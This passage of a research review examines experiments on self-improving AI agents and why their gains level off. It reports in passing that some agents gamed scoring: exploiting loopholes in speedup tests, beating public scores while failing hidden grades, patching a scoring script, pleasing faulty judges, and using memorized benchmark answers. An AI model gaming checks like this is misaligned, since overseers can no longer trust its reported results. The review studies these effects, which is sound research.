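In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced it with a version of upper confidence bound, a textbook method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Some later versions explored more when progress stalled.

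The final agents averaged 0.491 across paper review and robot training. They averaged 0.428 with random choice throughout and 0.532 with the designers' fixed rule. None of these differences was significant. As in the Self-Taught Optimizer, the loop rediscovered sensible known methods but did not clearly beat a good human design.

Scoring is harder to make editable, because an agent that controls its own score can raise it without improving. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, describe a system in which the evaluators also evolve. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period, and a challenger can replace it only by doing better on a set of examples with known answers. Those answers never change, so the system still relies on a fixed standard. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave. On the task of writing research papers,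 a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the resulting agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a version of hyperagents with fixed evaluators and a similar token budget. On mathematical proofs, the system with evolving evaluators needed about 76% more tokens to match the comparison agent's score, and it pulled ahead only after about four times as many.

### AIDE²: accepting changes on a hidden grade

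The hyperagents' largest gains came from very basic starting agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a more capable agent in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², tries to improve agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target accuracy, designing a fast heuristic for a scheduling problem, or improving another agent's scaffold.

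AIDE² consists of two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries many versions of a program, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then returns one version, and the system scores that version on private data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The grade of a rewritten agent a is its average private score over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ private score of the solution that a returns on task t

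The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The research agent never sees the private scores, so it cannot tune its solutions to them. This precaution mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that people at Weco AI, where Srikanth and colleagues work, had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Part of the rise may come from a patch in the final agent that fixed the scoring script for one task, where a single failed test case had made the script crash on every case.

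For held-out tests, Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (heuristic algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (weather model) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After rewrite 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

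The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence of general improvement. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. Its lead on the weather task is large but comes from three attempts at one task, and the other two leads are about the size of their standard errors or smaller.

Much of the improvement probably came from using the budget better. The starting agent put its full history into most prompts, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent used short summaries, which made prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left money for more attempts. It also switched between five general strategies instead of always refining the current best program. It added a rule against picking lucky high scores, but the rule never changed which program the agent returned.

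The rewritten agents also exploited scoring loopholes less often. On a separate set of tasks, agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the speedup survived in real use. The share of cases in which the speedup mostly vanished or the program crashed fell from 55% (21 of 38) to 32% (12 of 38). The human-built agent's share was 39% (15 of 38), too close to the final agent's to show a clear difference.

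### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement, but in the main run the human-built agent made every rewrite. That agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents it revised ran on the less expensive Gemini 3 Flash. After each accepted rewrite, the human-built agent revised the new version. By the definition used for the other systems, the main run was therefore a fixed-improver loop, and all seven improvements were made without self-reference.

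Srikanth and colleagues tested self-reference in a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test. They put the evolved agent from rewrite 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both had to improve the agent from rewrite 47, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but they consider the result inconclusive with only three runs each and say that more would cost too much.

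The agent from rewrite 47 outscored the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and the weather task. It was not measurably better at improving agents, even though the tasks used to select it included improving other agents' scaffolds, which is closer to self-improvement than most benchmarks are.

This seems to conflict with the imp@50 results for hyperagents, where evolved improvers beat the originals in every comparison. The different baselines probably explain the discrepancy. The evolved hyperagents were compared with an improver whose prompt did not mention the test results, while the agent from rewrite 47 was compared with one that engineers had refined for two years.

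## Did returns diminish?

In the longer runs, most of the gain came early. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 40.5% by its 24th agent, and the remaining 56 rounds added fewer than ten percentage points. Four other runs showed a similar pattern.

| Run | Start | End | Rounds | Where most of the gain fell | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, SWE-bench subset | 17% | 51% (peak 53%) | 15 | Jumps in rounds 4 and 9 | Yes, with a new high in round 14 |
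| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20% | 50% | 80 | First 24 rounds | Slowly; the best agent came after round 56 |
| The same with a fixed improver | 20% | 39% | 80 | Early rounds | No |
| Hyperagents, mathematics grading | 0.00 | 0.61 | 200 | Probably one step, when answers became readable | No |
| AIDE², private score | 0.703 | 0.778 | 99 | By rewrite 47, judging by held-out tests | No rewrite accepted after the 85th |

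The Self-Improving Coding Agent is the least clear case. Its best score rose by 21 points in the first four rounds, nine in the next five and six in the five after that, though the later differences are small enough to be noise. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average gain per edit fell during the run, according to He, which also suggests that improvement slowed.

Other runs are too short to show a trend. The Self-Taught Optimizer's mean accuracy rose for only one to three rounds, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's searches made only 24 edits each. A flat stretch also does not prove that a loop has reached its limit. On the Game of 24, Gödel Agent failed six times in a row before it wrote a search program that solved every puzzle.

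### Three ways to climb from 20%

Start and end scores alone cannot show whether a loop slowed down. Suppose three loops start at 20%. The first multiplies its score by 1.1 each round, so its gains grow. The second adds two points each round, so its gains stay constant. The third closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 51% each round, so its gains shrink.

| Round | 10% growth | Two points a round | A tenth of the gap to 51% |
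|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| 20 | impossible | 60.0% | 47.2% |

After ten rounds, the loop that adds two points a round and the loop that approaches 51% have almost the same score, although only the second is slowing. After twenty rounds, they are nearly 13 points apart. Seeing the whole curve would not help much to distinguish them in a short run, because they never differ by more than three points during the first ten rounds, and a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points.

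The loop with 10% growth would pass 100% in its 17th round, so it has to slow down however good its improver becomes. A percentage scale can make steady improvement look like slowing well before that point. An agent that scores 20% solves one task for every four it fails, so its odds of success are 1 to 4. If each stage of improvement multiplies the odds by four, the score rises from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%, and the gain per stage shrinks from 30 points to about four.

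This ceiling effect matters for an agent near the top of the scale, such as the Mendel Gödel Machine's at 93% on Polyglot. It does not explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's slowdown, because when the odds of success grow at a steady rate, percentage-point gains get larger between 20% and 50%. It would explain the slowdown only if the highest achievable score were well below 100%.

A curve of the best score so far also flattens for a statistical reason. If a loop made 80 independent attempts of equal quality, the nth attempt would set a new record with probability 1/n. The loop would then set about five records on average, nearly four of them in the first 24 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts are not independent, since good agents become parents of later ones, but some of its early gains may still reflect this pattern.

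### The cost of each point

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full system cost $22,000 and the control, a fixed improver, cost $10,000. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench at about $730 each, and the control gained 19 at about $530 each. The extra 11 points therefore cost an extra $12,000, or about $1,090 each, which is about twice the control's average.

This compares two separate runs, so it does not show how the cost changed within a single run. If the full system spent the same amount in every round, a rough estimate is that the first 24 rounds cost $6,600 and gained 20.5 points, or about $320 per point. The last 56 would have cost $15,400 and gained 9.5 points, or about $1,620 per point. The real difference was probably larger, because later agents tended to cost more to test.

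Part of the extra expense came from testing more viable agents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing costs up to $58 for an agent discarded after ten tasks, $350 for a typical viable agent and nearly $1,200 for a strong one that attempts 200 tasks. The full system produced about 15 more viable agents than the control, which would account for about $4,400 of the $12,000 difference. Longer tests of strong agents and the higher cost of running agents that make several attempts probably account for much of the rest.

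### Why a fixed ceiling makes gains shrink

In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave a general condition under which returns must diminish. Let V₀ be the starting value of a quality score, B the highest value the system can reach, and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. The expected score after any number of rounds is V₀ plus all the gains so far, and it cannot exceed B. Therefore

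η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If every gain is positive and the total is limited, the gains must tend to zero. A loop that starts at 20% under a ceiling of 80% can have at most 60 rounds with an expected gain of one point or more, and at most 600 with a tenth of a point or more. A loop can keep gaining at least some fixed amount every round only if the ceiling keeps rising. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this a stationarity dichotomy, because the outcome depends on whether the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same.

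The proof is short, and its algebra was checked by computer. Its main limitation is that it doesn't establish when the gains will start to shrink. Gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points fit under a ceiling 60 points above the starting score, so a loop could accelerate for some time first. The result also applies to every loop scored as a percentage, since no score can exceed 100%. Even an extremely good self-improver would level off on SWE-bench, so levelling off is weak evidence about the loop unless we know which ceiling it has reached.

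### When a scaffold can move the ceiling

An agent's maximum performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check patches it couldn't check before, so its maximum performance rises even though the model is unchanged.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues base their argument about frozen models on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can expand what the model reaches. The second is that each model has a final ceiling, which no scaffold it could build would exceed. If both hold, the current ceiling can rise during a run, but only as far as the final one, and going further requires changing the model. They conclude that safety auditors should track scaffold changes as well as retraining. They also point out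 that an expanding scaffold may still level off, because each expansion could add less than the one before.

Neither assumption has been proved. The final ceiling also applies only if the scaffold cannot use other models. Gödel Agent, for example, got its best results mainly by sending questions to stronger models.

*ReCreate* (2026) offers some evidence that scaffolds affect which problems a frozen model can solve. It compares five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but the five together solved 184, and only 52 were solved by every scaffold. However, five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems together than one run, because the model's answers vary. A fair comparison would give the best scaffold five attempts as well.

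Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to address this problem but did not run it. The experiment would keep the model fixed and compare scaffolds with no tools, with the ability to run tests, with the ability to search code as well, and with the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds. For each scaffold, it would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds only make success more frequent, the counts should converge as attempts increase. If better scaffolds also let the model solve tasks it otherwise could not, their counts should remain higher. Testing the first and last agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine this way would show how much of the 30-point gain came from each effect.

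### Diminishing gains from revising a patch

In their experiments, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested agents that revise their own patches, not their scaffolds. They used mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool runs commands, on 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku each tried every problem five times under each of three kinds of feedback, for 1,650 runs of four rounds each. The score was the share of a problem's tests that passed, and the table gives the average gain in the best score so far.

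| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The averages would tend to fall even without a ceiling, because solved problems add nothing to the averages in later rounds and the problems that remain are harder. Of 275 cases, the number that could still improve fell from 194 to 158 for Haiku and from 113 to 49 for Sonnet. If these are the same cases the averages cover, the gain per unsolved case fell from about 0.14 to 0.06 for Haiku and from 0.38 to 0.16 for Sonnet. Having fewer unsolved cases therefore explains only part of the decline, and the greater difficulty of those cases might explain the rest.

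Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the changes got smaller as the session went on. But the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions of human programming from before AI tools. Programmers often make large changes first and polish them later, so this kind of levelling off can happen without a frozen model.

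### The frozen model as a ceiling

The Darwin Gödel Machine could have slowed because of its model, its benchmark or the parts of the loop that its agents could not edit. Zhang and colleagues regard the model as an inherent limit, and their transfer test supports this view. The finished scaffold scored 9.5 points higher on the same tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the older model had evidently been limiting its score.

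Scaffolds built by people reached similar scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands scored within a few points of the evolved agent, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives 53.6% as the highest score among the scaffolds it compares. The Self-Improving Coding Agent peaked at 53%. These results suggest a limit not far above 50% for this model. But they come from different sets of tasks, and a very different scaffold might have done better, since the designers may all have drawn on the same ideas.

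### The benchmark as a ceiling

OpenAI's audit implies that an agent that has not memorized solutions can score at most about 84% on SWE-bench Verified, because the remaining tasks are seriously flawed. That ceiling is too high to have directly stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine at 50%, but flawed tasks can slow a loop earlier, because they make up a growing share of its failures as it improves. If flaws are as common in the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks as in the whole benchmark, about 33 of those tasks are flawed. If no agent passes them, they account for about a fifth of the starting agent's 160 failures, a third of the best agent's 100, and more than four fifths of the 40 failures of an agent that scored 80%.

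A loop that diagnoses its failures would therefore waste more and more of its effort as it improved. This effect was probably small in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its edits did not tend to repair the failures that prompted them anyway.

Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark flawed but cites an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an audit by the tool PAIChecker, which found that the official code change did not match the reported issue in 13.6% of tasks.

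Some tests are too weak rather than too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents, and all 30 agents changed rank. A gain of a few points on the original tests may therefore not reflect more correct repairs.

Memorized solutions can raise scores above the limit that unfair tests would otherwise set. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

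*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much this kind of contamination matters by removing affected tasks and recalculating the scores of the top ten agents. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, so a score of 75% would drop to about 66%. On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Contamination therefore affects scores most on hard tasks, where a loop's later gains would have to come from.

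The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's report of February 2026. Faulty tests make it hard to tell how much of this slowdown came from the models. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### The unedited outer loop as a ceiling

Experiments with hyperagents give some evidence that the outer loop, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit, was not the main limit on their progress. Hyperagents could edit the proposal step, but they still levelled off during runs of 200 rounds. When they could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their rules did no better than the one their designers had written. The comparison is imperfect because the hyperagents worked on different tasks with different starting agents.

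Test size is a more basic constraint. If two agents score near 50% and their true scores differ by ten points, it takes about 200 independent tests of each for that difference to equal two standard errors. A two-point difference takes about 5,000, because halving the difference quadruples the number of tests needed. Running both agents on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but they still rise steeply as improvements get smaller. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, 5,000 SWE-bench tests would cost about $29,000, more than the whole run cost.

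Test scores are noisy, so a loop with a fixed testing budget selects more by luck as its improvements get smaller. Its progress can slow even if the model still proposes good changes, because the loop can no longer identify them reliably. A better rule for choosing parents would help only somewhat, since it would rely on the same scores.

### Do scaffolds add less to better models?

If the model limits how much scaffold-editing loops can improve performance, a better model might raise that limit. It might also depend less on its scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives the range of SWE-bench scores that different scaffolds achieved with the same or closely related models.

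| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

With Opus 4.5 alone, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. The narrower range suggests that scaffolds matter less for stronger models, but the survey compares fewer scaffolds for Opus, and all of them scored close to the benchmark's estimated ceiling of 84%.

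*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model benefits from building part of its own scaffold during a task. The system, Live-SWE-agent, starts as mini-SWE-agent with instructions for writing its own tools. After each step, it prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. On a problem involving library catalogue records, for example, the agent wrote a program to display the records in readable form. The system does not carry its tools over to the next problem, so improvements cannot accumulate as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the results show how much new tools can improve the performance of several frozen models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

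| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 points | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 points | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 points | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 points | 12% |

The gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points, but they do not shrink as the models get better. They are larger for the two strongest models as a share of the remaining failures. This trend is uncertain because identical runs on this benchmark can differ by several points, and the improvement in all four models is more significant.

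Weak models can do worse when they write their own tools. In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%, often because it got stuck in a loop. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 62% to 76%. It gained only 4.8 points on the full benchmark, so the smaller test measures the effect only roughly. Still, the pattern resembles the Self-Taught Optimizer's results, in which GPT-4 improved its scaffold and GPT-3.5 usually made it worse.

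A simple scaffold can also achieve a lot without any search. With GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% of the full benchmark, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent in the 800-test comparison solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset with the same model.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that an agent cannot work at all without a loop or tools, that a few basic tools sharply improve performance, and that further additions mostly improve safety and convenience without solving many more tasks. The study offers this pattern as an intuition, but it fits the large early gains from better file editing in both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly reports that, on machine-learning tasks with strong models, adding hand-designed structures such as search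 trees or teams of agents brought little benefit and often lowered performance.

A loop could still find other improvements after the number of solved tasks levels off. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold around the same model changed the success rate by at most eight points, but the number of tokens (units of text) per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A search that aimed to reduce token use might therefore have much more room for improvement than one that aimed to raise the success rate.

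Scaffolds may also add more on tasks for which a model has not yet learned a good procedure than on standard programming tasks, where developers have trained models extensively. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small change to an agent's instructions with models including the recent GPT-5.6-sol. The change raised average scores in all four setups on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, and in seven of eight comparisons on another test, AGI Maze. Its effects on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were small and mixed.

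## What the loops say to the argument that complexity slows self-improvement

The slowdowns in these runs have specific causes, such as a frozen model or a benchmark with faulty tests. According to an older, more general argument, self-improvement will slow because intelligence is so complex that each advance in understanding it makes the next one harder.

### The complexity brake

The argument comes from *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human abilities by 2045. Kurzweil reasoned from the accelerating improvement of technologies such as computer chips. He predicted that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the present rate (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

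Allen and Greaves replied that faster chips would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs software, and people cannot write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They argued that this understanding does not accelerate, because as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. They called this the complexity brake.

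Allen and Greaves's main example is the brain. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution has refined each brain structure for a particular job, and the closer researchers look, the more variation they find. Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and suggests that cancer and macroeconomics follow the same pattern. One reader of his post objected that the world also looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. A good theory can sometimes overcome the slowdown that complexity causes, although Allen and Greaves point out that such breakthroughs don't come at predictable times.

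The writer Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, made a similar argument with numbers. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He gets 70% because √2 is about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But by the same rule the team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1. If the team did build an AI of 2, the rule has to be scaled to fit, and that AI should be able to build one of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Later generations would reach 3.4, then 3.7, and approach 4. The corrected version still has no explosion, but successors keep improving by shrinking amounts instead of getting worse.

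### Improvement without understanding

One reply is that a process can improve a system that nobody understands, as long as it can produce variants, measure them and keep the better ones. Allen and Greaves's own example, the brain, supports this, since evolution shaped it without understanding anything. Cannon (2011) similarly argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that, with good enough scans, people could simulate a brain without knowing how it works. Selection can improve on existing intelligence, which such a simulation would only reproduce.

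Language models are a more recent example. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the original argument's three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. AI developers took the third route. They used an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all of a model's billions of weights in whichever direction reduces its errors, so they didn't have to work out what each weight should be. Nobody can fully explain the result, which counts heavily against the claim that capable software requires a deep understanding of cognition. Complexity could still slow progress, because people have to discover better training methods, and those discoveries may become harder.

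Selection can also become more expensive as a system grows more complex. Testing a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. At that price, finding a useful change costs about $3,500 if one viable change in ten helps, and $35,000 if one in a hundred does. If useful changes become rarer as complexity grows, more trials will fail and self-improvement will still slow.

### The simple part and the complex part

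Within a narrow setting, the self-improvement loops support the reply that selection can find improvements without an understanding of why they work. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept useful changes without any theory of why they worked. In He's simulation, selecting among edits that gave no benefit on average was enough to reproduce the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score.

But the language models that proposed the edits drew on what programmers already understood about software, so the results are evidence for selection among informed proposals and much weaker evidence for selection alone.

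Something like a complexity brake appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine. As the agents became more elaborate, the fixed improver's edits failed more often, but the self-editing agents' edits did not. This was probably because the fixed improver still used a whole-file editor, not because the code had become harder to understand.

A larger limitation is that these loops changed only the simple part of the system. The Self-Taught Optimizer began with 22 lines of Python, and a programmer can read even the later agents' scaffolds. The language model is the part that is hard to understand, and people had trained it before the loops began and kept it frozen. The loops did not have to find better weights or a better way to train them, so they could not test the complexity brake where Allen and Greaves expected it to matter. The loops' slowdowns are also poor evidence for the brake, because they happened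 while the code was still fairly simple.

### An optimistic reading

Zhang and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards AI that improves along an "open-ended, self-accelerating trajectory". They compare it to science, in which new tools lead to discoveries that lead to more tools. Their best argument rests on the assumption that agents that code better also edit themselves better, so each gain in coding ability would help in the next round. They also see no reason for the method to stop at scaffolds. In their framework, agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left this for later because of the amount of computing it would need. Since the agents use Python, a general-purpose language, they could in principle write any program that a computer can run.

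A sceptic can answer that a programming language's generality determines which programs can be written, but not which ones a search will find. The link between coding ability and self-improvement is also weaker than the optimistic argument requires. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, higher-scoring parents did not make better edits, and in AIDE²'s ignition test, the evolved agent was no better than the human-built one at improving agents. The design allows self-acceleration, but the experiments have not produced it.

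### A cautious reading

Chen and colleagues conclude that open-ended self-improvement is still limited by computing power, by the decline in quality that can follow when models train on their own output, and by the need for an outside check on what counts as better. In the work they survey, self-improvement is strongest where that check is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

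Self-improving programs have long depended on an outside judge. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the user with a benchmark, but people had written the benchmark, chosen coding ability as the goal and fixed the rules of the search. On this view, its agents found better ways to meet a goal, but the procedure they worked within could not improve.

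An optimist can reply that these were choices made for particular experiments. Hyperagents later edited the procedure that proposed changes and, in one experiment, the rule for choosing parents. A fixed goal also doesn't necessarily limit progress. A percentage score stops at 100%, but scores on a speed test can keep improving for as long as anyone can write faster programs. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can see only what the leading AI companies publish, so the most advanced loops may be missing from the evidence. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which research problems to pursue remained a bottleneck.

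The cautious reading describes the published experiments better, but it is less secure as a prediction because it depends on limits that later researchers may remove. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In a research note, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement with no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement already exists by the first definition, and one of the clearest examples is a system that helped train the model it runs on.

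### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system draws earlier programs from a database and prompts Gemini with them and their scores for specific edits. It runs the edited program, scores it, and adds it to the database.

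Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that runs one heavily used calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into smaller pieces. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

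The large difference between the two figures arises because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If it takes up a share f of the original training time and becomes s times as fast, the overall saving is

saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s at 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by about 19%, so f must be about 5% to save 1% overall. If "23% faster" instead means that the running time fell by 23%, f is about 4%. These are estimates, because Google DeepMind does not give f and the 1% is rounded.

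The formula, known as Amdahl's law, also gives the limit on how much time further work on the kernel could save. If f is 5.3%, a kernel twice as fast as the original would save 2.7% of training time, one ten times as fast would save 4.8%, and an infinitely fast one would save 5.3%. A second 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8% of the new total, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of training time. To keep making large overall savings, the loop would have to improve many different parts of training.

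AlphaEvolve has improved some other parts of Google's systems. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel, which calculates attention, by up to 32.5%. Engineers had already optimized much of this code, so small overall gains are unsurprising. Less polished software may leave more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

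Cutting training time by 1% is valuable when training is so expensive, but it is weak feedback. If every new generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. The saving also makes the same model cheaper to train without making it more capable. Google could spend the savings on a better model, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better models, so both halves of a feedback loop exist. They did not measure how much AlphaEvolve improves with each cycle of the loop.

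The resources needed to produce these gains are also unclear. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) finds the savings at Google impressive but says too little information is available to evaluate them in depth. He asks Google DeepMind to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing power its results required. The company does say that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. In its 2026 update, the company calls the system a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing chips, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

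AlphaEvolve provides better evidence for the reply from selection than the scaffold loops do, because it improved code that experts had long worked on. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuit designs as counterintuitive yet efficient enough to build into the company's next chips. Selection can evidently find improvements that experts overlook. But selection still needs a reliable automatic test, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve also made training more efficient without having to discover what makes a model more intelligent, and the complexity brake would apply most directly to that discovery.

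### Loops that change the weights

Other systems let the loop change the model itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAL, in which a model writes training material or instructions for updating its own weights. The system trains the model on this material, tests it, and uses the result as a reward, so the model learns to write material that leads to better updates. For instance, a model might read an article, write down what follows from it, train on those notes, and then answer questions without seeing the article.

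SEAL is evidence that a loop can improve a model's weights without anyone understanding them. It is also more self-referential than the Darwin Gödel Machine in one respect, because the model being updated writes its own training material, whereas o1 proposed the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes. But SEAL adjusts a model that people have already trained, which is a much smaller job than designing and training a better successor.

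Research on such loops is growing quickly. Of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 340 concern models that improve by training on data or feedback they generate, and 69% of those appeared in 2026. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, a model may learn to produce outputs that a faulty judge scores highly, or its outputs may become less varied as it trains on them. The improvements last because they are stored in the weights, but the quality of the generated data and feedback limits them. Ren and colleagues describe changes to a model as slower but more stable than changes to a scaffold, which are easier to reverse.

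These systems weaken the claim that self-improvement must stop at a frozen model's limits. They also make feedback quality more important, because bad feedback can now affect the model as well as the code around it.

### What economic models need to know

Economists treat the complexity brake as a question of degree, asking whether returns to research diminish faster than AI adds to research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a world in which AI has taken over AI research while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Better software supplies more research labour, which produces better software. Two of the key parameters are how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over and the return to software research, which determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

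In a simple version of such a model, the level of software S depends on all the research effort so far, E:

S ∝ Eʳ

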